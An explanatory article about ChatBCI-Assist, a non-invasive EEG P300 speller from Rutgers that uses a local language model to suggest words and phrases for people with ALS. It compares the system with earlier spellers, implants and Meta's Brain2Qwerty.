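# ChatBCI-Assist, a non-invasive brain-controlled typing system designed for people with ALS

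## What was announced and who it is for

ChatBCI-Assist is a typing system for people who can neither speak nor use a keyboard. The user wears a cap of electrodes and watches a screen where letters, words and whole phrases flash in quick succession. A computer infers from the brain's electrical response which item the user wants. Some of the words and phrases come from a language model, the type of program behind chatbots. When a suggestion is good, the user does not have to spell the message letter by letter. Engineers at Rutgers University in New Jersey designed the system for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

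Rutgers announced the work on November 20, 2026. In its release, which Targeted News Service redistributed, the university called the system "one of the fastest noninvasive brain-computer communication interfaces of its kind". Ten healthy volunteers wrote an average of 19.7 characters per minute when they had to copy sentences exactly and 30.7 when any wording with the same meaning counted. Those speeds are nearly two and nearly three times, respectively, what is possible with dictionary prediction, an older method that completes words from a fixed list. *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (Łysoń, 2026), an article for the Polish technology site CHIP, reports these figures and adds that the researchers are still only planning trials with people who have ALS.

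The scientific paper behind the release is in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering*. 张 (2026) reported on November 25 in *无需逐字拼写*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that it was in the journal's new issue. The paper is very probably a manuscript that Jiazhen Hong lists in *JiazhenHong CV* as a 2025 submission to the same journal, titled *Spelling the Unsaid* and co-authored with P. Rao, W. Wang and L. Najafizadeh. Hong is a doctoral candidate at Rutgers, and the manuscript's subtitle describes a speller that works by meaning and uses a language model retrained for the purpose, so the university, journal and method all match. The identification is not certain, because titles and author lists can change during review. If it is right, the core of the work dates from 2025, about a year before the headlines.

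ChatBCI-Assist builds on three earlier papers. Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh's *ChatBCI* (2024) described a program that sent requests over the internet to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and displayed the returned words as extra keys beside the letters. Hong's publication list also includes two conference papers from 2025. One addressed how to decide when a speller has shown enough flashes to stop and select an answer. The other presented ChatBCI4ALS, a version for people with ALS that aimed to capture the user's intent instead of an exact string of letters. ChatBCI-Assist has all of these elements, but its language model runs on the user's own computer, so private messages about health or bodily needs no longer have to be sent over the internet.

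### What ALS takes away

Moving a muscle voluntarily takes at least two nerve cells. An upper motor neuron carries signals from the motor cortex, the strip of brain surface that controls voluntary movement, to the brainstem or spinal cord. A lower motor neuron carries them from there to the muscle. ALS kills both types of neuron. A muscle that no longer receives signals weakens, shrinks and eventually stops moving, but the person can usually still feel touch, hear and see.

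The order of losses varies. In most patients, weakness starts in an arm or a leg. They may have trouble with buttons, and they lose the ability to type before they lose speech. In a smaller group, it starts in the mouth and throat, so speech slurs and fades while the hands still work, and the person can keep writing messages on a phone for a good while. Later, the two groups have similar symptoms. According to *iPhoneme* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from brain implants, patients lose the ability to speak, to swallow and eventually to breathe. Weakness in the tongue and jaw makes speech difficult or impossible (ALS News Today, *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*). Failure of the breathing muscles is the usual cause of death. A ventilator can keep a patient alive past that point, sometimes for years, and the weakness mostly reaches the eye muscles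 during those years.

People who have lost their speech but can still use their hands don't need a brain-controlled speller. The number who do need one is hard to estimate. *iPhoneme* puts the number of people living with ALS worldwide at 222,000 to 250,000, and the share who develop dysarthria (slurred speech from weak muscles) at 78 to 93 percent. Multiplying the two gives 173,000 to 232,500 people, and the paper counts all of them as unable to communicate through natural speech. That is surely too many, because dysarthria ranges from slight slurring to the complete loss of intelligible speech, and the share of patients who develop it at some point is larger than the share who have it today. The number who have lost both speech and the use of their hands must be smaller still.

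Thinking often survives ALS because the disease mainly damages the motor pathway. Understanding a question, remembering a name and deciding what to answer depend largely on other parts of the brain. 张 writes that many people in the late stages keep their cognitive abilities basically intact and lack only a way to express what they think. However, roughly one person with ALS in ten also develops frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front and sides of the brain that alters behavior and language, and milder trouble with planning or finding words is more common. These impairments matter because the device requires sustained attention to a flashing screen, and tests on healthy volunteers cannot show their effect.

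*Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a news item from the US National Institutes of Health, describes existing aids for people who lose speech, from simple picture boards to programs that turn typed text into synthetic speech. These aids can be slow or limited in vocabulary, and some depend on a movement that the patient may no longer be able to make. In advanced ALS, the usual aid is an eye tracker. A camera follows the user's eyes, a computer calculates where on the screen they are pointing, and the user picks a letter or word by resting their gaze on it. Patients can use eye trackers for longer than aids that rely on other movements because the nerve cells that drive the eye muscles resist ALS better than most other motor neurons.

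ALS News Today reports that eye trackers and similar aids often become harder to use as the weakness caused by ALS advances. An eye tracker requires the user to move their gaze to a small target and hold it there, so it works poorly once they can no longer keep their eyes steady. Rutgers hopes ChatBCI-Assist will help people in this position, but Łysoń points out that it also requires visual attention. The user has to see the screen well enough to notice when the wanted item flashes. The people who stand to gain most are therefore those whose eye control has become too unreliable for a tracker but who can still follow what is on a screen. Only trials with patients can establish how many such people there are and how well a system of this type would serve them.

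### Reading signals from the brain

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands or text without using muscles for the output. *Towards Predictive Communication*, a review of language models in such systems, stresses that recording and decoding happen in real time, which separates a BCI from a medical brain scan that a doctor studies afterwards. An eye tracker can also be used to type, but it is not a BCI because it measures the work of muscles rather than measuring the brain directly.

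BCIs can record brain signals from inside or outside the skull. Invasive BCIs use electrodes that a surgeon places on the brain's surface or in its tissue, close to the cells they record. One implanted system turned imagined handwriting into text at up to 90 characters per minute, according to *Towards Predictive Communication*. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), one participant with ALS and another with a spinal cord injury typed on a standard keyboard layout by trying to move their fingers. NIH reported in July 2026 that a man who could not talk because of paralysis had used a BCI to speak at home.

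*iPhoneme* estimates that only 22 to 31 people worldwide had received an implant that can produce speech by 2025, across all clinical trials. Brain surgery carries medical risk and requires a specialized hospital and a long follow-up, and the implant's signal can degrade over time. Someone who is already frail and has trouble breathing may reasonably decline the surgery or may not qualify for it.

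Non-invasive BCIs do not require opening the skull. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheap, safe and decades old, but its electrodes are separated from the brain by bone and skin. The signals that reach them measure millionths of a volt, and each electrode picks up the blurred sum of a very large number of cells. A blink or a clenched jaw produces a larger voltage than most of the signals researchers want. An implant can distinguish attempts to move different fingers, but an EEG cap generally cannot do so reliably. Designers of EEG systems therefore look for a few coarse responses that are detectable through the skull and build the whole writing method around them. Rutgers' claim that its system is among the fastest applies within this slower class.

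The language model is meant to make up for some of that slowness. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. After "Could you bring me a glass of", it gives "water" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one, and it can string likely words together into complete phrases. It has no access to the user's brain. It uses the text so far and the context of the conversation to suggest phrases, which the user can accept or ignore. 张 gives the example of a person who wants to convey "I want water" and can select a fuller, politer request for somebody to pour a glass, making one choice instead of many.

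### What "writing with thoughts" means here

Łysoń and 张 both explain that ChatBCI-Assist recognizes only a conscious choice among the options on the screen and does not read thoughts. Łysoń's explanation appears below a headline that translates roughly as "Writing with thoughts has become faster without surgery", which will lead a newspaper reader to picture someone thinking a sentence and the sentence appearing. Plenty of other coverage of BCIs uses similar words.

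The cap picks up the P300, a small rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event they were waiting for. To choose the word "water", the user keeps their attention on it while the rows and columns of the display flash. When the row or column containing "water" lights up, the user's brain responds, and the computer uses the timing to work out which flash caused the response. The signal doesn't carry the word's meaning, so the P300 would work just as well if the same position held a picture of a cup or a symbol the user had learned five minutes earlier. The method resembles an older one in which a helper reads the alphabet aloud and the patient blinks at the right letter, except that the user doesn't need to move a muscle to answer.

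Specialists can be imprecise about this too. *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models*, a study of spellers that work on the same principle, describes them as translating scalp signals "into speech in the form of virtual commands on a computer screen". The part about virtual commands is accurate, but "into speech" overstates what the spellers do.

Other EEG systems come somewhat closer to the popular picture, though none of the systems described here transcribes silent reflection. In the University of Florida's *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the user imagines letters one after another, such as H, E, L and P, and a small neural network classifies the EEG and puts the letters on a screen. The university's phrase "write with their thoughts" has some justification, since the user doesn't have to find each letter on a display. But the user must imagine each letter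 on purpose, and the program can only choose from a fixed set of classes. Imagination can also work as a simple switch. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, describes a speller called Hex-o-spell in which the user imagines moving the right hand to turn a needle on the screen and moving a foot to stop it at a group of letters. The imagined movements are unrelated to the content of the message. Implants that restore speech decode the attempt to talk, using the commands the brain sends to muscles that no longer respond.

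ChatBCI-Assist cannot type out a user's private thoughts, because it detects only which item on the display the user is waiting to see flash. If the phrase the user wants is not on the display, they must spell it out with the letters, which are always available. Each choice takes time and concentration, however short the word, so a system of this type can become faster by needing fewer flashes to recognize a choice or by producing more text from each choice. The first problem is much older. In 1988, the psychologists Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin described a P300 speller with letters and commands in a grid of six rows and six columns, and ChatBCI-Assist still finds the wanted item in essentially the same way.

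## How a brain response picks an item on a screen

A selection is one completed choice of a letter, word or phrase on the screen. The time each selection takes limits typing speed on every P300 speller, because the user must still make one selection to accept even a perfect suggestion from a language model.

### The rare event

Psychologists evoked the P300 in the laboratory long before anyone used it for typing. In the standard experiment, the oddball task, a person watches a stream of events, ignores the frequent ones and responds to a few rare ones. *A P300-based Brain-Computer Interface with Stimuli on Moving Objects* explains that the wave appears when an event is at least partly unpredictable and either catches the person's attention or calls for a response. The response can be purely mental. For example, speller users often silently count how many times their letter lights up.

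Brain responses can identify the wanted item more accurately when items flash in an unpredictable order. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Plug-and-Play P300-Based BCI With Zero-Training Application*, built a system in which four icons lit up one after another while the user attended to one of them. The program identified the wanted icon 85.2 percent of the time with a random order, but only 71.5 percent with a fixed order, which was tested on a separate group of 16 people. The brain responses in the fixed-order group were also weaker. Kim and Kim had suspected that a fixed order might help, since users would know when to concentrate and would miss fewer flashes.

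### Rows, columns and the crossing

Farwell and Donchin arranged 36 items in a grid and flashed whole rows and columns in random order. A round took 12 flashes, compared with 36 if the items had flashed one at a time. Each item lights up in only two of the 12 flashes, once with its row and once with its column, so the one the user wants is still rare enough to evoke a P300. If the third row and the fifth column produce the strongest responses, the user wanted the item where they cross.

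In an example from *P300 brain computer interface*, a review of the field, flashing each of 36 characters individually 15 times takes 54 seconds. Flashing the rows and columns 15 times takes 28.8 seconds, even with longer flashes and longer gaps between them. In an experiment the review cites, single-character flashes evoked larger P300s, but users spelled 77.9 percent of characters correctly with them, compared with 85.3 percent with row and column flashes.

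According to *Non-invasive EEG-based BCI spellers from the beginning to today*, the 1988 system reached up to 95 percent accuracy and needed about 26 seconds per symbol. A 25-character sentence would therefore take almost 11 minutes, most of it spent repeating the flashes.

### Why one flash is not enough

The P300 after a single flash is hard to find in the EEG because other brain activity often produces larger voltages. Repeating the flashes helps because the P300 arrives at roughly the same delay after every flash of the wanted item, while other brain activity is equally likely to raise or lower the voltage at that moment.

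Suppose the response is s microvolts and the background varies with a standard deviation of σ microvolts. Adding up n recordings makes the response n × s, but the background grows only to √n × σ because its ups and downs partly cancel. The ratio of response to background is therefore √n × s/σ, and averaging instead of adding gives the same ratio. If the response is 5 microvolts and the background 10, one flash gives a ratio of 0.5, four flashes give 1 and sixteen give 2. Doubling the ratio takes four times as many flashes. This rule assumes that the response stays the same size, but it may change when the user is tired or distracted.

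Other non-invasive methods have the same difficulty. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a paper on recognizing speech from brain recordings made outside the skull, concludes from earlier work that noise still limits what researchers can decode from a single recording and that combining several is essential. Collecting several recordings is easier with a speller, because the computer controls the flashes and can repeat them.

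### From voltages to a key

To add up evidence, the computer must first turn each flash's EEG into a number. The team's earlier system, described in *ChatBCI*, used the signal from 16 electrodes during the 700 milliseconds after each flash. At 250 measurements per second, that is 175 voltages per electrode. Averaging them in short blocks left 15 per electrode, or 240 numbers for each flash.

A classifier then reduced the 240 numbers to one score, which is high when the flash probably contained the wanted item and low otherwise. The team used stepwise linear discriminant analysis, a standard choice for P300 spellers. "Linear" means the score is a weighted sum, and "discriminant" means the weights are set to separate flashes with the wanted item from those without it as cleanly as possible. "Stepwise" means the method chooses which of the 240 numbers to use by adding them one at a time, starting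 with the most informative, and dropping any that stop contributing once others are in.

The weights come from a calibration session in which the screen shows the user which key to attend to, so the correct key is known. In ChatBCI, this session covered 20 keys with five rounds of flashes each, for a total of 1,300 flashes, 200 of which contained the indicated key. Each user needs their own calibration because brains respond differently. In *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models*, the peak came 200 to 500 milliseconds after the flash, depending on the person. On that study's recordings, the simple linear method conveyed more information per minute than two more elaborate classifiers, a support vector machine and a random forest, and did about as well as a third.

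ChatBCI's keyboard had five rows and eight columns, so 13 flashes covered it once. The program ran eight rounds for every selection and added up the scores for each row and column:

S(i) = s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, 8)

Here s(i, r) is the score of row or column i in round r. The program selected the key where the row with the highest total crossed the column with the highest total. Both had to be correct, so if each were correct 95 percent of the time, independently of the other, the key would be correct only about 90 percent of the time.

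One selection therefore took 13 × 8 = 104 flashes. The wanted key was in 16 of them, eight times with its row and eight times with its column. A new flash began every 140 milliseconds, so each round lasted 1.82 seconds and was followed by a one-second pause. Including these pauses, eight rounds took 22.56 seconds. A two-second break after the selection brought the total to 24.56 seconds, ten of which were pauses.

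That is hardly faster than the 1988 speller, although ChatBCI's grid had four more keys. ChatBCI's gains over ordinary spelling came from its word suggestions. Even with 104 flashes per selection, only about 78 percent of selections were correct when the seven volunteers spelled letter by letter. Correcting a wrong letter takes two more selections, one to delete it and one to try again, which adds 49 seconds.

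### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed number of rounds, such as eight, is too many for some users and too few for others. For a user with a clear P300, the totals may point to one key after three rounds, while a user with a weak response may need more than eight. Łysoń reports that ChatBCI-Assist uses adaptive stopping, which ends the flashes as soon as the system is confident enough of the choice. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) describes the basic procedure, in which the program checks its confidence after each round to decide whether to stop.

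The 2025 comparison of flashing patterns describes one way to calculate the confidence. From the calibration data, the program estimates how scores are usually distributed for flashes that contain the wanted item and for flashes that don't. For every item on the screen, it calculates how probable the scores so far would be if that item were the wanted one. It multiplies this by the item's language prior, the probability a language model gives the item before any brain signal comes in, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The flashes end when one item passes 95 percent or after ten rounds, whichever comes first.

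An invented example with ChatBCI's 40 keys and timings shows the effect. Suppose all keys start out equally likely, and each round makes the wanted key a certain number of times more probable relative to every other key. (In reality, keys that share its row or column are harder to rule out than the rest.)

| Gain in relative probability per round | Probability after 3 rounds | Probability after 8 rounds | Rounds to pass 95% | Time per selection |
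|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (weak response) | 17% | 87% | 10 | 30.2 s |
| 4 times (medium response) | 62% | over 99% | 5 | 16.1 s |
| 10 times (strong response) | 96% | over 99% | 3 | 10.5 s |

With eight fixed rounds, all three users would wait 24.56 seconds. Adaptive stopping cuts that by more than half for the user with the strong response. The user with the weak response waits longer than with fixed rounds but gets fewer wrong letters. A good language prior shortens the wait further. For the medium response, a key that starts at 50 percent probability passes the threshold after three rounds instead of five. The designer can also lower the threshold, which speeds up every selection but causes more errors.

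Mainsah (2015) tested the method with people with ALS, using a speller that adjusted the amount of data it collected to the quality of their EEG. Participants conveyed 100 to 300 percent more information per minute than they did with a fixed amount of data. The algorithms also used knowledge of the user's language, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole gain. Still, a gain of that size suggests that a good part of ChatBCI-Assist's speed could come from shorter selections, apart from any text its language model writes.

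### Other ways to shorten a selection

Researchers have also tried to improve the flashes. Flashing rows and columns has two known weaknesses. A flash in the row next to the wanted letter can draw the user's attention and cause a false response. When a letter's row and column flash one right after the other, the user may not notice the second flash.

The checkerboard pattern addresses both problems. It sorts the letters into two sets, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and flashes groups from only one set at a time, so neighboring letters never light up together. However, it needs more flashes per round. The combinatorial pattern reduces the number of flashes by giving each letter its own pair out of nine. Nine flashes form exactly 36 pairs, enough for a 36-item grid that would need 12 flashes with rows and columns.

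Ten healthy users tried all three patterns in the 2025 comparison, with adaptive stopping and a language model switched on throughout. They averaged 14.6 characters per minute with rows and columns, 13.8 with the checkerboard and 14.0 with the combinatorial pattern, and the differences were not statistically significant. The checkerboard was the most accurate, with no errors, and was significantly better than the combinatorial pattern, which was 93.8 percent accurate. The study suggests that adaptive stopping evens out the differences, because a program that stops once an item is likely enough no longer depends much on how many flashes make up a round. Ten users are too few to rule out a small advantage for one pattern, but the study recommends working on language models and word prediction instead, as the Rutgers team did.

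Kim and Kim went further by eliminating both repetition and personal calibration. They trained a neural network on recordings from 37 people and used it, unchanged, on 34 new ones. The users controlled a lamp through four icons in the corners of the screen, for commands such as switching it on or changing its color. Each icon lit up once, for 400 milliseconds, with an animation of a finger pressing a button. A selection took about 2.5 seconds, including computing time. Users achieved 85.2 percent accuracy, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

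This would be very useful for patients who find a calibration session exhausting, but it does not carry over directly to a keyboard. Picking one of 40 keys through four-way choices takes three selections, or about 7.5 seconds, and if errors were independent, all three would be right only 62 percent of the time. The users were also healthy and mostly in their twenties, and they had practiced for 50 rounds before the test.

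Another approach is to make mistakes quicker to correct. When a speller displays a wrong letter, the user's brain produces a recognizable response to the error. Schmidt and colleagues had their program look for this response after each choice. If the program found one, it canceled the choice and started the flashes again. Eleven participants spelled 49 percent faster on average, and those who made the most errors gained the most. Their speller was slow to begin with, at about two characters per minute.

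### Selecting is not decoding

All these systems detect only whether a flash was the one the user was waiting for. Other systems are designed to recover the text itself, either from brain activity that accompanies language or from the movements a person makes to produce it. The best-known non-invasive example is Meta's Brain2Qwerty. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded 35 healthy volunteers while they typed. According to *DECOMEG*, the published dataset, the volunteers were native Spanish speakers selected for accurate typing. They read each sentence word by word, kept it in mind and typed it without seeing what they wrote.

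Some recordings used EEG and others magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and gives a clearer signal. Brain2Qwerty predicted each key from the half second of signal around the keystroke. A second stage revised these predictions using the whole sentence, and a language model then corrected the spelling. When one participant mistyped a sentence as "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", the system produced the intended "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

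The Brain2Qwerty study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that an average of 29 percent of characters were wrong with MEG and 65 percent with EEG, slightly better than in the 2025 preprint. The EEG output was rarely readable. P300 spellers get most letters right with the same kind of cap, but their task is easier. The computer makes a yes-or-no decision about each flash, has the exact time of the flash, and can repeat it if the answer is unclear. Brain2Qwerty had to choose among 29 characters after a single keystroke.

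Brain2Qwerty mainly reads brain activity that controls the fingers. Lévy and colleagues found that when it was wrong, it tended to pick a key close to the right one on the keyboard, as expected if it distinguishes finger movements rather than words or meanings. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether the rhythm of the typing revealed the letters. It replaced the MEG data with artificial signals that preserved the alignment with the keystrokes. Accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 percent, close to the 3.45 percent expected from guessing, so most of the information came from the brain.

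Meta presented a second version in June 2026. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had nine people type 22,000 sentences in an MEG scanner, recording each person for ten hours. The system got 39 percent of words wrong on average. The first version's error rate was 29 percent, but that counted characters, and one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so the higher figure does not mean the system got worse. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that 78 percent of words were right for the best participant. Part of the improvement came from a large language model fine-tuned on the brain recordings. Accuracy also kept rising as the team added data, though each further gain required multiplying the amount.

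The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) states that the second version cannot work in real time and needs to know when each key is pressed. But Meta describes it as capable of real-time decoding, and i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* says that it works from the continuous signal without keystroke times. The Next Web's description fits the first version, which had to wait for the complete sentence, so the article probably confuses the two. It also objects that an MEG scanner fills a room and belongs in a hospital, which applies to both versions.

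The larger obstacle for people with ALS is having to type. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typing-related brain activity opens a new route*, present the first version of Brain2Qwerty as a new path to communication. But *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets out a contest in decoding speech from brain recordings, states that there is "currently no clear path" to use by patients who cannot move their fingers. Implants show that such a path may exist. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, report that the two people who typed with Brown University's implant system needed as few as 30 calibration sentences. However, their electrodes were inside the skull, and Brain2Qwerty's results come from healthy people pressing real keys.

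## How language models reduce the number of selections

The Rutgers engineers concentrated on getting more text from each selection, while Meta's decoders and the implants are designed to recover more information from the brain. Łysoń describes the aim of ChatBCI-Assist as reducing the number of decisions a message requires, and compares it to the suggestions on a smartphone keyboard.

A language model can help a speller in three ways. It can supply a language prior, which the computer combines with the brain signal to work out which letter the user is attending to. It can fill extra keys with words, so that one selection completes a word or adds the next one. It can also offer whole phrases, so that one selection may finish the message. A language prior makes selections quicker or more reliable, but the user still has to spell every letter unless they can select a suggested word or phrase.

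### Combining a language prior with the brain signal

Spellers combine the two with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for updating a probability when new evidence comes in:

P(letter | signal, text) = P(letter | text) × P(signal | letter) ÷ Z

P(letter | text) is the language prior, and P(signal | letter) measures how well the recorded EEG fits that letter. Z is the sum of the product of these two terms over all the items on the screen, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

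Suppose the user has spelled WATE and wants an R, but the noisy recording fits T better than R, by 0.6 to 0.3. After WATE, the language model gives R a prior of 0.9 and T one of 0.01.

- T: 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006
- R: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

The signal favored T by two to one, but the prior favored R by 90 to one, so R is 45 times as likely as T. R therefore receives 0.27 ÷ 0.276, or about 98 percent, of the probability the two letters share. A user who wanted T, perhaps for an unusual surname, would need considerably more flashes to select it.

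The simplest language models get their priors by counting. *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Mora-Cortes, Manyakov and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a user who has typed WH. The program counts how often WHA, WHB, WHC and so on appear in a large collection of texts, and divides each count by the total. No English word begins with WHT, so a T here is almost certainly a recognition error, and the prior corrects it before it reaches the screen.

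Counting gives a letter a prior of zero if the sequence it would complete is missing from the collection. Because the program multiplies the prior by the evidence from the brain signal, the user could never select that letter, however clear the signal. Programs avoid this by falling back on shorter sequences. In *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026) use the example of "cat". If the word is missing from the collection, the program can estimate the chance of a T after CA from how often T follows A.

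Such priors improve accuracy. In its overview of earlier spellers, *ChatBCI* describes an experiment with twelve six-letter words in which a letter-sequence model raised the share of correct selections from 68.1 to 79.6 percent. Drawing the priors from probable words helps further. According to *Towards Predictive Communication*, a speller that did this was 89.7 percent accurate, compared with 83.7 percent for a simpler model, and was slightly faster.

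### From letter tables to word lists

In 2000, Donchin and colleagues said they planned to build the statistical structure of English into their speller. Mora-Cortes and colleagues found that few groups acted on such ideas for years after that.

The simplest approach is to arrange the keyboard by letter frequency. In a speller from Bremen, the user moved a cursor one step at a time from E, the most common English letter, with other frequent letters nearby and rare ones farther away. A fixed layout cannot adapt to the word being written, so other systems rearranged the letters as the user typed. In one, the user found a letter by repeatedly choosing among three groups. Only six different letters followed "WHAT A W" in that system's text collection, so the user could reach the O of "wonderful" in two selections instead of three.

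Dictionaries allowed programs to fill in letters automatically. After UNIQ, the only possible next letter is U, so the program can add it without the user selecting it. In a simulated P300 speller, this method supplied about one character in eight. A dictionary can also list likely words once the user has typed a few letters. With the commercial prediction program WordQ2, users wrote a 58-character sentence in under 13 minutes, compared with just over 20 when they spelled every letter, according to the overview in *ChatBCI*.

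The way suggested words appear on the screen also affects the user's effort. Some early spellers numbered the words, so the user had to find the word, remember its number and then select that number on the grid. Mora-Cortes and colleagues report that this increased mental workload, and that placing the words on flashing keys could reduce it. 张 writes that the volunteers who tested ChatBCI-Assist said the AI-assisted system took less effort and was easier to learn.

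A word list that ignores the rest of the sentence is of little use until the user has typed at least one letter, because almost any word could come next. Large language models use all the text typed so far, and the preceding conversation if it is provided, so they can often suggest a word before the user types its first letter. *Towards Predictive Communication* reports that the first letter of a word was still the hardest for all the tested models to predict, and that earlier typing errors made their predictions worse. OpenAI's GPT-2 did best on clean text but was among the models most affected by errors. Correcting a typing mistake therefore also improves the suggestions that follow.

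### Words as extra keys

The Rutgers team describes its earlier system, ChatBCI, as the first P300 speller to use a large language model. A journal version of the 2024 paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. GPT-3.5 supplies the words on ten of ChatBCI's 40 keys, five down each side of the keyboard. ChatBCI has no language prior, so the program selects keys based on the EEG scores alone.

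Whenever the text changes, the program sends GPT-3.5 the text so far and, in a separate message, a standing instruction that states the task, the number of suggestions and the format of the answer. The program then splits the reply into separate words and puts them on the keys. GPT-3.5 either completes a word or predicts the next one, depending on the text. After "I WANT TO B" it suggested BE and BUY, and after "I WOULD" it suggested LIKE and WANT.

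When the user selects a suggestion, the program replaces everything after the last space with that word and adds a space behind it. Choosing BUY after "I WANT TO B" therefore replaces the B. If the text already ends in a space, the program adds the word to the end, so the user can chain words together with one selection each. However, someone who has spelled "I WOULD" by hand must select a space before choosing LIKE, or the program will replace WOULD and leave "I LIKE".

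The sentence "I would like to have water" has 26 characters, including spaces, and illustrates how many selections each type of suggestion can save. *ChatBCI* gives the figures for words, and the last row adds the case where the whole sentence is on one key.

| Way of writing | Selections | Keystroke savings |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter and space | 26 | 0% |
| Perfect completion after the first letter of each word | 12 | 54% |
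| A plausible mix of letters, completions and next words | 10 | 62% |
| Perfect prediction of every next word | 6 | 77% |
| The whole sentence on one key | 1 | 96% |

Seven healthy volunteers, only one of whom had used a speller before, tested ChatBCI. Each chose a picture of an apple, water, a restroom or a phone and made up a sentence about it. They copied the sentence with suggestions and then again letter by letter. The average time was 10.43 minutes with suggestions and 27.55 minutes without, a reduction of 62.14 percent.

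Suggestions saved 53.22 percent of keystrokes, calculated by comparing only the selections that moved the text forward with the number of characters in the sentence. This figure is lower than the time saving because it excludes mistakes and corrections. In total, volunteers made about 17 selections with suggestions and 44 without, a 62 percent reduction that matches the time saved. The sentences averaged 26 characters, so roughly 18 of the 44 selections were mistakes or corrections.

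Selections also took longer than planned. ChatBCI's flashes and pauses add up to 24.56 seconds per selection, but the reported totals work out to about 37 seconds per selection, with or without suggestions. Waiting for GPT-3.5 cannot explain the difference, because the program sent it no requests during letter-by-letter spelling.

Results varied widely between volunteers. With suggestions, one wrote "I want to go to the restroom" in eight minutes instead of 40. Another took slightly longer to write "I want some water" with suggestions than without, because 28 percent of the selections were wrong. That volunteer completed two words from their first letters but never chose a predicted next word. The two volunteers who saved the most keystrokes, about 66 percent each, wrote four of their seven words by choosing predicted next words.

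Selections were also more accurate with suggestions, at 88.77 percent compared with 77.89 percent. Fatigue is a more likely explanation than the predictions, which *ChatBCI* partly credits. The program did not use the predictions to recognize keys, so they cannot have improved its recognition. Everyone did the letter-by-letter task second, and it took almost half an hour on average. One volunteer lost concentration and left the sentence incomplete. The order of the tasks probably made the suggestions look somewhat more helpful than they were.

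In another task, the volunteers improvised a sentence beginning with H. They were told to avoid spelling and use as many suggested words as possible, and they could leave incorrect selections in the sentence. They saved 80.68 percent of keystrokes and wrote 8.53 characters per minute, about three times as fast as when copying. The fastest result, 11.24 characters per minute, was a text that began "home decor magazine subscription trends design ideas" and continued in the same way for 104 characters. Someone with a specific message is unlikely to write such a text. The task measures how quickly the keyboard produces text when the user is willing to follow its suggestions. For a patient with a particular request, the savings would probably fall between those of the two tasks.

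Two volunteers were also offered keys with more than one word. One volunteer used such a key to add "and the future" in a single selection and wrote 14 words with 13 selections. Predicting one word at a time would have required at least 14.

### Whole sentences on offer

*MindChat* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) made sentence suggestions a regular part of a speller. Each of its 40 keys flickers at a particular rate or rhythm, and when the user looks at a key, the visual areas of the brain respond in step with its flicker. The computer identifies the key from 1.5 seconds of EEG, using this response rather than the P300. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had described another flicker-based speller with a large language model some months earlier, although Wang and colleagues call MindChat the first.

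After every selection, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests five words and two complete sentences. It receives the conversation so far and the user's text, and its instructions contain worked examples. The examples were especially useful for completing words, because the models at first had trouble producing words that matched the letters already typed.

Ten people who had never used a BCI each copied 16 lines of dialogue about everyday life or healthcare. They needed an average of 13.39 keystrokes per line, over 62 percent fewer than the 35.91 needed to spell every letter. The time fell less, by just over 32 percent, from 145.71 to 98.05 seconds. The figures for letter-by-letter spelling come from a simulation that used each participant's recognition accuracy.

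The two percentages differ because suggestions made each selection slower. Dividing time by keystrokes gives about 4.1 seconds per selection without suggestions and 7.3 seconds with them. Users had three seconds to consider the options, and GPT-4o took another one to two seconds to respond. This delay would hardly matter in ChatBCI, where a selection took 37 seconds. It matters more in ChatBCI-Assist because adaptive stopping shortens each selection, which increases the share of time the user spends reading suggestions.

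Wang and colleagues also simulated spelling without recognition errors to compare GPT-4o with an older method that completes words from a dictionary. The table shows the averages per line for isolated everyday remarks and for replies in longer healthcare conversations.

| Method | Everyday remark: keystrokes | Everyday remark: seconds | Healthcare reply: keystrokes | Healthcare reply: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
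| Letter by letter | 30.78 | 124.68 | 25.48 | 102.94 |
| Dictionary | 17.62 | 103.92 | 16.32 | 96.12 |
| GPT-4o | 13.94 | 102.34 | 8.72 | 62.12 |

For isolated remarks, GPT-4o saved keystrokes but almost no time compared with dictionary prediction. In the healthcare conversations, it cut keystrokes by about half and time by 35 percent. A caregiver's question narrows down the likely answers, but dictionary prediction cannot use the question. The advantage of a large language model therefore depends heavily on whether its input includes what the other person just said.

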